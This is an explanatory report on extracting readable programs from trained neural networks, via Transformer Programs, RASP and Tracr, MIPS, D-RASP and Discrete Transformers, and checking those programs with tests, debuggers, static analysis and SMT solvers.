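# Using static analysis, unit tests and debuggers on code extracted from neural networks

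## What does it mean to decompile a network, and what do the three kinds of tool do?

Decompiling a neural network means turning all or part of a trained network into program code. In ordinary software, a compiler translates human-readable source code into machine instructions, and a decompiler tries to turn those instructions back into readable source code. Like a compiled program, a trained network runs and often gives right answers, but it consists of numbers that no person wrote or can easily read. An *extracted program* is readable, runnable code meant to compute what the network, or the part under study, computes.

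Decompiling a network is appealing because programmers already have good tools for finding faults in code. Anyone can test a network by feeding it inputs, but stepping through its computation line by line, or reasoning about its text, requires code. Most research so far concerns small networks that count, sort or match brackets, where the right answer is undisputed. A smaller body of work deals with parts of language models such as GPT-2 and Llama.

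### Weights and the parts of a transformer

A neural network computes its output from its input by multiplying and adding, with a few simple nonlinear steps in between. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. A programmer chooses the network's layout, but the weights are set by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them slightly over many examples to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. So if a network learns to sort lists, nobody has written down how it does so, and any method it uses is somewhere in the weights.

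Nearly all the networks discussed below are *transformers*, the standard design for language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the textbook account of them. A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and usually single digits, letters or brackets in the small networks. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (512 in the original transformer). The *residual stream* at each position is a running total that starts as this vector. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own.

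An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. The current position supplies a vector called a *query*, each candidate position supplies a *key*, and a score measures how well the query matches each key. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to take a weighted average of the information at the candidate positions, and adds the result to the stream. The names "query" and "key" also appear in extracted code.

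An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron; textbooks also call it a feedforward layer) works on each position separately. It computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

where $x$ is the vector at that position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are shorter lists of them, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula fits on one line, but the tables don't. With the original transformer's sizes, 512 and 2,048, a single MLP layer holds about 2.1 million numbers, and a large language model may stack 96 or more such layers with attention layers in between.

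One last table of weights turns the final vector into *logits*, one score for each possible answer. In the small networks, the answer is normally the option with the highest logit.

### What people mean by decompiling

Security researchers use "decompile" to mean recovering a network from a compiled program file. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes BTD, a tool that reads an x86 executable and returns the network's operations, their connections, their dimensions and the weights. "Decompile" can also mean writing out the network's arithmetic exactly as code, weight by weight. Such code is about as hard to read as the weights were.

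This report is mainly about recovering a readable algorithm from a network, which is more ambitious than writing out its arithmetic. For a network that counts tokens, the written-out arithmetic would be a great many multiplications, while the algorithm would be something like "for each token, count the tokens equal to it". From here on, *decompilation* means extracting a readable program like this from a network's weights or behaviour.

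Researchers can make a network easier to decompile by constraining it during training, or they can take an ordinary network and try to simplify it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrite a transformer as a very large program, then prune the program to try to make it readable. Pruning can change the program's outputs, so it is important to check its *fidelity*, which is how closely its outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs. The usual measure of fidelity is *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer.

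### Three tools on a five-line function

The function below takes a list of tokens and a position `i`. It should return how many times the token at that position occurs in the list.

```python
def count_at(tokens, i):
    count = 0
    for t in tokens:
        count += (t == tokens[i])
    return min(count, 6)
```

The loop adds one to `count` for each token in the list that equals the one at position `i`. The last line returns `count` or 6, whichever is smaller. That cap is the planted bug, and it imitates a real one. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) describes an extracted program that correctly counted seven copies of a token but answered six, because seven was missing from its list of possible answers.

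The cap is a bug only if it violates a *specification*, a precise statement of what the correct output is or of a property that every output must have. Someone who wanted a display reading "six or more" would have written the same five lines. Suppose the specification is that the function returns the exact number of occurrences for every position in every list of one to seven tokens drawn from six symbols. Those 335,922 lists are the *declared domain*, the same one that Lee and colleagues used for their counting task. A *counterexample* is a concrete input on which the function breaks its specification. This function has six, each a list of one symbol repeated seven times, such as seven 4s.

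A *unit test* runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. Given the list `[3, 5, 3]` and position 0, the function returns 2, as expected, so the test passes. Given seven 4s, it returns 6 instead of the expected 7, so the test fails. Tests can only reveal bugs that the chosen inputs trigger, and random inputs rarely trigger this one. Seven random draws from six symbols all match once in 46,656 tries on average, so a batch of 2,000 random seven-token lists would miss the bug about 96% of the time.

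With a domain this small, the tester can run every list, which settles the matter for that domain. This soon becomes impractical as the domain grows. With sixteen symbols, there are about 18 billion billion lists of length sixteen.

A *debugger* lets a programmer stop a running program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and look at the values of its variables. If the programmer sets a breakpoint on the last line and runs the function on seven 4s, `count` is 7, but the function then returns 6. So the loop works and the fault is in the return statement, which a failed test alone would not have established. A debugger shows only one run at a time, so the programmer must already have an input that goes wrong, or at least suspect one.

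*Static analysis* draws conclusions about a program from its text, without running it. One common form tracks the range of values each variable could have. Here `count` starts at 0, the loop runs at most seven times, and each pass adds 0 or 1, so `count` lies between 0 and 7 when the loop ends. After the cap, the result lies between 0 and 6. The specification requires 7 for some lists, which the function can never return. The analysis covers every list in the domain, so it finds this error without anyone having to think of the seven 4s first.

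The same analysis can also raise a *false alarm*, which is a warning about a result that can never occur. The result here is always at least 1, because the token at position `i` always matches itself. But the computed range starts at 0, so a check that the result is at least 1 produces a warning. This happens because the analysis tracks ranges and discards the fact that one of the comparisons must succeed.

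A quicker analysis might follow the loop for at most six passes. Within those passes `count` never exceeds 6, so the analysis would treat the cap as making no difference and report no problem, which would be a *missed bug*. A *sound* analysis never misses a violation of the kind it checks for, though it may raise false alarms. The range analysis above is sound, unlike the six-pass version. Soundness is relative to the kind of violation being checked, so a sound check for division by zero would correctly report no problem in `count_at`.

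An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or proves that none exist. To use one on `count_at`, you treat the seven tokens and the position as unknowns, write the function's output as a formula in those unknowns, and add the constraint that the output differs from the true count. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) explains, for circuits taken from transformers, that a solution is then a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists proves the property over the whole domain. For the function as it stands, the solver would return seven equal tokens. If the last line were changed to `return count`, the solver would prove that no counterexample with seven tokens exists, but shorter lists would need the same check.

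A solver delivers either a concrete failing input, as testing can, or a proof, as static analysis can. But it works on a formula, and someone has to translate the program into that formula correctly. Lee and colleagues, who use a solver called Z3, accept a counterexample only after running the extracted Python on it and seeing the wrong answer. When the solver finds no counterexample, there is no equally quick check, and they point out that one still has to establish that the formula represents the program accurately.

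### RASP and Tracr

Python is convenient for extracted programs, but it can express many computations that a transformer can't perform. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Its central operations are `select` and `aggregate`.

`select` compares positions with one another and records which pairs satisfy a condition. Take the three-token input `a b a` and the instruction `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, which asks for each position which positions hold the same token:

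| Token at this position | Matches first `a`? | Matches `b`? | Matches second `a`? | Number of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| `b` | no | yes | no | 1 |
| `a` | yes | no | yes | 2 |

The yes and no entries are the output of `select`. They correspond to an attention head's pattern, with rows for queries and columns for keys.

`aggregate` takes a table like this and a list of values, and for each row it averages the values in the selected columns. An attention head also averages, which means that counting takes an extra step. To count the `a`s, a program selects all three positions in every row and averages the list `[1, 0, 1]`, which has a 1 wherever the token is `a`. This gives 2/3 in each row, which the program multiplies by the input length, 3, to get the count, 2. RASP's `selector_width` operation counts the selected entries in each row directly, which gives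 the last column of the table. A transformer needs an attention layer followed by an MLP layer to do this.

RASP also allows arithmetic and logic on each position separately, which corresponds to the MLP layers. It has no loops whose number of passes depends on the data, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. This should make static analysis easier, since such loops are a large part of why ordinary software is hard to analyse.

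Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a given RASP program needs. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are `x`. The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve of them encode the input, one marks whether the current token is `x`, and one holds the answer. An ordinary trained network is much less tidy. Because Tracr's users know in advance which algorithm the weights implement, they can test whether an interpretability method recovers it.

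Tracr's compiler includes a small static analysis. Before assigning space in the residual stream, it works out which values each variable in the program could take. Lindner and colleagues' rules guarantee that this set includes every value that occurs, but it sometimes also includes values that never do. Such extra values waste a little space in a compiler, but in a bug-finding tool they would cause false alarms like the warning about a zero count.

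### Where the idea comes from

Tracr turns a program into weights, and doing the reverse is much harder. Elhage and colleagues had already compared studying transformers to how programmers turn complicated binaries back into readable source code. At that stage the comparison was an analogy, and the work mostly produced diagrams and written explanations.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that let a script convert the trained models into Python. They proposed that people could then debug the models with standard code-analysis tools, such as breakpoints in a Python debugger, and tried this on a sorting program. They acknowledged that the programs could be complicated and unintuitive, and left automatic analysis of the code to future work.

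They describe the Python as functionally identical to the transformer behind it. Where that holds, the network gives the same wrong answers as the code, so the tools apply directly to the network. But this needs checking. Lee and colleagues, working with networks of the same design, can't assume that the network during training, the network after its choices have become discrete, and the extracted code all give the same answers, so they score each separately. The standard is looser for networks trained without such constraints. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as faithful once match accuracy reaches 90%.

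The five-line function would agree with a network that counts perfectly on 335,916 of the 335,922 lists, a match accuracy of 99.998%. Every tool described above would correctly report a bug in the function, but the network would not have that bug. The reverse is also possible, since a flawless program could be extracted from a network that gets those six lists wrong. So for each result the tools give about an extracted program, we also need to ask whether a bug in the code is a bug in the network.

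## How can a network be trained so that code can be read off it?

One way to get code that matches its network is to restrict the network so tightly during training that it is nearly a program already, and converting it to Python is mostly transcription. Friedman and colleagues call a transformer restricted this way a *Transformer Program*. The restrictions make training harder and rule out some computations that an ordinary transformer does easily.

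### Inside a Transformer Program

In an ordinary transformer's residual stream, the same numbers can hold different pieces of information. A Transformer Program keeps them separate by dividing its stream into named variables, each with its own block of numbers. Every component appends a new block instead of adding to the old ones. Most variables are *categorical*, meaning that they take one of $k$ possible values. Each value is stored *one-hot*, as a block of $k$ numbers with a 1 in the position for that value and zeros elsewhere.

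Friedman and colleagues' smallest example works on sequences such as `a1b2b2a`, which alternate letters and numbers and end with a letter. The correct output is the number that followed that letter earlier, which is 1 in this case. The network has two layers with one attention head each. Its stream starts with two variables, `tokens` and `positions`, and each head appends one more. With $k = 10$, each of the four variables takes up ten numbers, for a total of 40 per position.

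Each head has three *gates*, one each for its query, key and value. A gate is a one-hot vector with an entry for every variable in the stream, and the 1 marks the variable that the head reads. The head also has a *predicate matrix*, a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row. Rows stand for query values and columns for key values, so each query value matches a single key value. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ pick out the query and key variables from the stream $x$, the matches are

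$$S = xW_Q\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(xW_K)^\top$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 if the query value at position $i$ matches the key value at position $j$. This is the same kind of yes-or-no table that `select` produces in RASP.

The head then applies *hard attention*, copying the value from just one matching position. If several positions match, it takes the nearest. If none match, it takes the first token, which marks the start of the sequence. An ordinary head would average the matches, but the average of `a` and `b` isn't a token. Because this head copies a single value, its output is another categorical variable with a readable value.

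Copying from one position works poorly for counting, so Friedman and colleagues add *numerical attention* heads, which sum a numerical variable over all the matching positions. One such variable, `ones`, equals 1 everywhere, so its sum is the number of matches. When they trained networks with only categorical parts, accuracy at counting each token's occurrences fell from 100% to 83.20%.

An MLP in this design reads two variables and outputs one categorical variable. It is an ordinary small network with unreadable weights, but two categorical variables have only $k^2$ possible pairs of values, so the conversion script can run the MLP on every pair and write the results as a lookup table. This also works for counts, because a count can't exceed the length of the input.

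Finally, a classifier computes each answer's logit by adding up a contribution from every variable. Its weights remain real numbers after conversion, and the Python reads them from a separate table. Even a fully converted program therefore ends in a sum of learned decimals, and some of the wrong answers discussed later in this report arise in that sum.

### From a head to a Python function

In the letters-and-numbers network, the head in layer one copies the previous token. The head in layer two uses that copy to find the right number. Slightly simplified, and with clearer names, the layer-two head becomes:

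```python
def matches(token, previous_token):
    if token == "a":
        return previous_token == "a"
    if token == "b":
        return previous_token == "b"
    # one branch for each remaining token

pattern = select_closest(previous_tokens, tokens, matches)
output = aggregate(pattern, tokens)
```

Each branch is one row of the predicate matrix, and the gates determine which variables appear as arguments. In the input `a1b2b2a`, the final `a` matches the position whose previous token is `a`, and the head copies the `1` at that position. The program got every example in a held-out test set right.

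The layer-one head compares positions, and its function also has a branch for each value: position 3 matches position 2, position 4 matches position 3, and so on. The code never subtracts one, so the rule doesn't extend to longer sequences. Position 9 is an exception, because it matches position 0 instead of position 8. This is harmless, since position 9 is always the last and no other position reads its copy, but it would be hard to notice in a table of weights.

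Code with a branch for every row gets long. The conversion script merges branches that give the same result, makes an MLP's most common output the default, and deletes branches that no input can reach. For one bracket-matching task, this shortened the program from 9,975 lines to 892.

### Training with choices that harden

Training works by small adjustments, and a gate can't move slightly from one variable to another. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a score for each option and, during training, replace the choice with a blend of the options. The technique is called *Gumbel-Softmax*. Rafiuddin and Khan (2026), in *Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers*, use it in a different design and write it as

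$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log\alpha_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log\alpha_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\log\alpha_i$ is the learned score of option $i$, and $y_i$ is its share of the blend. The random noise $g_i$ changes from draw to draw, so training tries out different options. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how even the blend is. Leaving out the noise, three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get these shares:

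| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 epochs (passes through the training data). The conversion script then keeps only the highest-scoring option for each gate and each row of each predicate matrix.

### Accuracy and program length in 2023

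The original experiments used inputs of up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and up to 8 for the rest. These are the results for the best network on each task. Accuracy is the share of individual output tokens that were correct, which is a more lenient measure than the share of answers that were entirely correct.

| Task | Required output | Accuracy | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The input backwards | 99.79% | 713 |
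| Histogram | How often each token occurs | 100.0% | 160 |
| Double histogram | How many distinct tokens occur equally often | 98.40% | 423 |
| Sorting | The input in order | 99.83% | 635 |
| Frequency ranking | Distinct tokens, most common first | 75.69% | 666 |
| Dyck-1 | Whether brackets balance so far, one type | 99.30% | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | The same with two types | 99.09% | 733 |

Standard transformers did better on all of these tasks except the two histogram tasks, perhaps because numerical attention gives Transformer Programs a ready-made way to count. With sixteen symbols and inputs of up to sixteen tokens, the largest gap exceeded 50 percentage points. The two were closer on ordinary text. When tagging names in news stories, Transformer Programs had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the standard transformer. On four text-classification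 datasets, they scored within three points of the standard transformer and were slightly ahead on two. All of the networks, including the standard ones, were small.

The poor results on longer inputs seem to come mainly from training. Friedman and colleagues wrote out how a Transformer Program with two layers and one head per layer can reverse a sixteen-token list. Trained from scratch, the same network got about 24% of tokens right. They then set the gates and predicate matrices by hand and trained only the rest, and three runs scored 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. When they left just the layer-two predicate matrix to training, no run scored above 40.3%.

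Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, used more flexible attention and a blend that shifts gradually from Gumbel-Softmax to sparsemax, which can give an option a share of exactly zero. They report 91.81% accuracy on double histogram, against 66.78% for the original method. But the 66.78% comes from their own rerun, and the original method had scored 98.40% in 2023, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain is real. On frequency ranking, the new blend alone shortened the program from 1,334 lines to 920 but lowered accuracy from 76.44% to 73.61%. All the changes together raised accuracy to 80.80%. When Lee and colleagues implemented the changes themselves, accuracy on frequency ranking averaged 64.98%, well below the plain version's 81.78%.

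### What hardening loses

Lee and colleagues separately score the *soft model*, which is the network during training, when it blends the options for each choice; the *hard model*, which keeps one option for each choice; and the Python program. These scores can be far apart, as they are for an addition network.

After 71 of 500 epochs, the soft model got 90.50% of complete answers right. Lee and colleagues extracted a program from the same checkpoint and ran it on 5,000 examples, and it produced the right digits in 14.16% of them. The program's test was easier, because the filler after the answer counted only toward the soft model's score.

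The likely reason is that later components can learn to use blends of variables. If a gate gives a share of 0.6 to one variable and 0.4 to another, extraction keeps one and deletes the other, so the later components receive inputs unlike those they trained on. If this run followed Lee and colleagues' default schedule, the temperature at epoch 71 was still about 1.3, which is high enough for considerable blending.

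Training this run until the blends disappeared helped, but its final score was only 56.12%. A different run finished at 69.60%, even though its soft model had never scored as high as this one's. So the best soft score isn't a reliable guide to which run will yield the best program.

In the double histogram results, hardening caused nearly all the loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained five networks with the same settings and different random seeds. Before hardening, every network got more than 99.89% of complete answers right. The final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%.

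At a high temperature the soft and hard models disagree, so a good soft score is weak evidence that the code is good. As the temperature falls they come to agree, but possibly on worse answers. Rafiuddin and Khan prove a bound on the disagreement in their own design, which shrinks as the temperature falls and grows with the number of steps in the computation. Such a bound can't guarantee that the discrete computation is any good.

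A reported number may therefore describe the soft model, the hard model or the Python program, and it's important to check which. In Lee and colleagues' study, the score for frequency ranking after retraining is for a soft model. The exhaustive histogram checks were run on hard models, and the line-by-line explanations of wrong answers are about Python programs. Friedman and colleagues' claim that code and network are functionally identical applies to the hard model and the Python program, provided that the conversion script has no bugs, but not to the soft model. The addition comparison is directly between the soft model and the Python program, so it can't separate the effect of hardening from any error in the conversion.

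### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the named variables, the gates and the falling temperature, but each variable in its *Discrete Transformer* is a single real number. Each attention head only copies one number from one position. Very small MLPs do the arithmetic, normally taking two numbers and returning one. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables. Training uses Lai-Dang and colleagues' blend, with the temperature falling from 10.0 to 0.1.

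Real numbers have infinitely many possible values, so a function of them can't be written out as a lookup table. Zhang and colleagues instead infer what each part of the network does from its behaviour on validation data. They test whether each head copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a short formula that fits them. They then work backwards from the output, substituting these rules and formulas and dropping variables with very small weights.

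One task is to output 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The core of the extracted program is two lines, where `V0` is the current bit and `V1` and `V2` both hold the previous one:

```python
V3 = ((V1 - 0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

That isn't very readable, but multiplying it out gives almost exactly $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. With the printed two-decimal coefficients, the code returns 0.995 when the bits differ and a value within 0.015 of 0 when they match. Zhang and colleagues round outputs to the nearest integer before scoring, so the result is correct in every case.

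Their benchmark has 29 tasks, 24 of them with integer answers. The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of those 24. The other four were binary addition (0.99), balanced brackets (0.98), binary division by three (0.67) and a simulation of magnetic motion (0.02). In all four, the program's error was about as large as the network's training error, which suggests that the networks hadn't learned the tasks and that the extraction was faithful to what they had learned. MIPS, an earlier extraction method for recurrent networks, scored 1.00 on 21 of the 24. It can't handle the five tasks without integer answers, which involve continuous quantities such as the height of a falling object.

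Zhang and colleagues also varied the network's size on three tasks, training each configuration with three seeds. All three seeds succeeded in every configuration that had the parts its task needs. Adding the last two numbers needs one head and gives a 22-line program; the differing-bits task needs a head and an MLP and gives 25 lines; a spring simulation needs two heads and gives 28 lines. Larger networks gave programs of up to 124 lines for the same tasks, largely because several heads did the same job. In one large configuration, penalising the output weights cut the three programs from 78, 85 and 96 lines to 22, 42 and 34. These programs are far shorter than the ones Friedman and colleagues extracted, but many of the tasks are also much easier than sorting or ranking.

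Even a very short program can depend on the training format. The inputs here contain ten numbers, and a network computing a running total outputs the totals after them. The extracted code adds the latest total to the number nine places before it. This is the correct number to add only because the input has ten numbers, so the code would add the wrong numbers if the input were longer.

The two designs therefore give different kinds of code. A Transformer Program's Python lists what the hard model does for every value its variables can take. A Discrete Transformer's program is a set of formulas fitted to recorded behaviour. The formulas are more compact and may hold for unrecorded values, but they may also fail there, so their fidelity must be measured even against the hard model.

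Hardening seems to have gone better than in Lee and colleagues' runs. The soft model's error fell first, and the gap between the soft and hard models closed a little later as the temperature dropped. Slower cooling also helped. In a large network on the spring task, cooling over 100 epochs instead of 25 cut the mean squared error from 0.00369 to 0.0000004. But the addition network above still lost a third of its accuracy with 500 epochs, so slow cooling does not always work.

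### What the constraints cost

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves a limit on hard attention. It considers transformers that have no information about position numbers and whose heads each attend to one position, on one side of the current one. These transformers can check exactly the *star-free* patterns, which can require that `a` and `b` alternate but not that a string of `a`s has even length. The proof also shows that every such transformer can, in principle, be decompiled into a version of RASP whose only values are true and false.

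Hard attention alone also can't decide whether a list has more ones than zeros, which is why a Transformer Program needs separate counting heads. Ordinary transformers can learn the task. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small ones that succeeded even on inputs longer than those in training.

Hard attention isn't always weaker than soft attention. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that soft attention is strictly less expressive than hard attention if a network stores its numbers with a fixed precision. With enough positions to average over, each one's share becomes too small to represent. All these theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, though, and for inputs of eight or sixteen tokens, size is the more practical problem.

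Lee and colleagues wrote several Transformer Programs by hand to see how large they would be. Their program for adding $n$-digit numbers has $n + 2$ layers, because the carries take one layer per digit. Their frequency-ranking program has only two layers, but its lookup table grows roughly as $N^V$ for $N$ tokens and $V$ symbols. With seven tokens and six symbols, the table has about 118,000 entries. Lee and colleagues don't claim that their programs are minimal, so smaller ones may exist.

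Some of the restrictions serve only to make the code readable. For example, each query value matches one key value, so a head can't easily express "less than", which hand-written sorting programs rely on. When Friedman and colleagues let each query value match several key values, accuracy was similar but the code was harder to understand.

The Discrete Transformer is more limited. Each attention head copies one number and each small MLP combines two, so adding up a longer list within a single pass may take more layers. A two-layer network with two-input MLPs failed to compute whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones. It could have combined two bits in the first layer, then included the third bit in the second layer, so this looks like another failure of training. Three-input MLPs solved the task, but with more inputs, symbolic regression has more formulas to search through.

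Finally, both designs require training a new network from scratch, so neither can extract code from a network that already exists.

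## Can code be recovered from a network trained in the ordinary way?

An ordinary network has no gates or named variables for a script to transcribe, but researchers have recovered complete programs from some small networks that each do a single task. For language models, they have produced code that approximates individual parts.

### MIPS and recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, the method that Zhang and colleagues later used for comparison. It extracts Python from recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. A recurrent network keeps a *hidden state*, a vector that it updates at each step:

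$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current input, $y_i$ is the current output, $h_i$ is the hidden state, and $f$ and $g$ are small MLPs. These equations already describe a loop. MIPS has to find readable variables to replace $h$ and readable formulas to replace $f$ and $g$.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can learn the task. It trains five networks at each size it tries, and a size counts as large enough if at least one of them gets every answer in a test batch right. Of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, 16 needed a hidden state of one number, and the most demanding needed 81 numbers.

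The weights of even a very small network look random, partly because many different sets of weights give the same outputs. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix $A$ makes no difference if the rest of the network undoes it. If $f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b$, the new weights are

$$W' = AWA^{-1}, \qquad V' = AV, \qquad b' = Ab$$

and $g$ starts by multiplying by $A^{-1}$. MIPS uses this freedom to choose an $A$ that leaves the numbers in the hidden state as independent of one another as possible. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. Without this clean-up, the code for adding the last five numbers had updates such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, the code stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them up.

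The next step turns the hidden state into integers or bits. When the inputs are whole numbers, the hidden state can take only certain values, and these are often evenly spaced. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a one-number hidden state with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. Each value therefore fits

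$$h = 1.5k + 0.2, \qquad k = 1, 2, 4, 5$$

and the program can use the integer $k$ instead of the decimal. It doesn't matter that no input produced $k = 3$. For hidden states with several numbers, MIPS does the same with the areas or volumes of grid cells. Real hidden states are slightly noisy, so it tries various tolerances and keeps the grid that gives the most compact description of the data.

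The zero point of such a grid is arbitrary, which probably explains some odd constants in the extracted code. This is the program for a running total, slightly tidied:

```python
def f(s):
    a = 884
    ys = []
    for x in s:
        a = a - x
        ys.append(-a + 884)
    return ys
```

The variable counts down from 884 and the output line reverses this, so any other starting number would work equally well.

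If the hidden states form $2^b$ clusters instead, MIPS treats them as $b$ bits. It tries every way of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. At this point $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for formulas that reproduce them. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients, then every formula of up to six symbols. For the addition of two binary numbers, it found:

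```python
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the current digits of the two numbers, `b` is the carry, and `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program uses the addition method taught in school. Michaud and colleagues translated it by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers. There are only about a million such pairs, so testing them all would also have proved the code correct.

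MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, where solving a task meant producing a program that was right every time. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so the other 30 are failures of extraction. GPT-4 Turbo, working only from example inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current language models.

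Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries in a lookup table, so no short formula fitted it exactly. Others failed because the network used its hidden state as a continuous quantity, as in tasks that involve finding the number that has occurred most often. When the formula search finds nothing, MIPS inserts a placeholder, so the resulting program runs but gives wrong answers.

MIPS works on networks trained in the ordinary way, but it uses the smallest network it can find for each task, and existing networks are usually larger than they need to be. Michaud and colleagues also left transformers to future work.

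### Rewriting a transformer as D-RASP

Huang and colleagues work with small GPT-2-style transformers trained by standard methods. They first rewrite each transformer in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a variant of RASP in which `select` gives numerical scores instead of yes or no, and `aggregate` takes a weighted average, as a real attention head does.

The rewriting relies on the residual stream being a sum. Before the first layer, the vector at each position is a token vector plus a position vector. An attention score multiplies a query from one position by a key from another, so it expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first of these is

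$$\text{token}(i)^\top \left(E^\top Q^\top K E\right) \text{token}(j)$$

where $\text{token}(i)$ is the one-hot vector for the token at position $i$, $E$ is the table of token vectors, and $Q$ and $K$ are the head's query and key weights. Multiplying out the bracket gives a single table with one row and one column per token. Each entry is the amount that a pair of tokens contributes to the score, so the table is readable even though $E$, $Q$ and $K$ are not. The same expansion works for later layers, with more terms.

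*Layer normalisation* gets in the way of this. Before each attention layer and MLP, a GPT-2-type network subtracts the average from the vector in the stream and divides by the standard deviation. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, the terms can't be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can stand in for the division:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

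If the two sides are equal, the D-RASP program provably computes exactly what the transformer does. In a real network the two sides are at best approximately equal, so the method trains the constants $\gamma'$ and then checks how well the outputs still match.

The resulting program can be enormous. One task is to find the most frequent character in a string, and Huang and colleagues trained two networks on it, with four heads per layer. Their line-counting formula gives these totals:

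| Kind of line | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | 16 | 16,161,616 |
| `aggregate` | 8 | 8,888 |
| Operations from MLPs | 10 | 11,110 |
| Contributions to the logits | 20 | 20,000 |
| Bias and final prediction | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 56 | 16,201,616 |

Each head makes a new version of every variable, and the MLP then doubles the total, so every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, and each of its heads needs a `select` line for each of the four million pairs of variables.

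### Pruning the program

Most of these lines are unnecessary. The method attaches a trainable switch to each connection in the program. Training rewards agreement with the original network and penalises the number of connections that stay on. The method starts with whole groups of lines, so it never has to write out all 16 million.

After pruning, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with ready-made ones from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". If none fits, it tries to make the table sparse, with integer entries. MLPs that match nothing in the library stay as learned functions, which a person must interpret from sample inputs and outputs.

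Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different penalties and take the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 90%. An input counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network on every token of the answer. A successful program can still differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

For the task of finding the most frequent character, both networks were reduced to the same three-line program. It averages the one-hot token vectors over the string, uses each character's share of the string as its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If 60% of the characters are `a`, `a` gets the highest logit.

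A network that copies lists that have no repeated tokens also gave a very readable program. The program first labels each position with the token before it. Then it finds the position whose label equals the current token and outputs the token there. Friedman and colleagues' letters-and-numbers network uses the same two-step lookup, but this network was unconstrained. Interpretability researchers call the second step an *induction head* and have found the pattern in large language models too.

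The sorting program is short but harder to read, because its two central parts, a `select` table and an MLP, matched nothing in the library and are still learned numbers. Given `10 15 4 9`, the network should output `4 9 10 15`, so after 9 it should output 10, the next larger number. The table's scores are highest where the key is slightly larger than the query, so the average consists mostly of 10, and the MLP turns this average into a definite choice. When no larger number is left, the attention spreads out, and the MLP turns the resulting average into the end marker.

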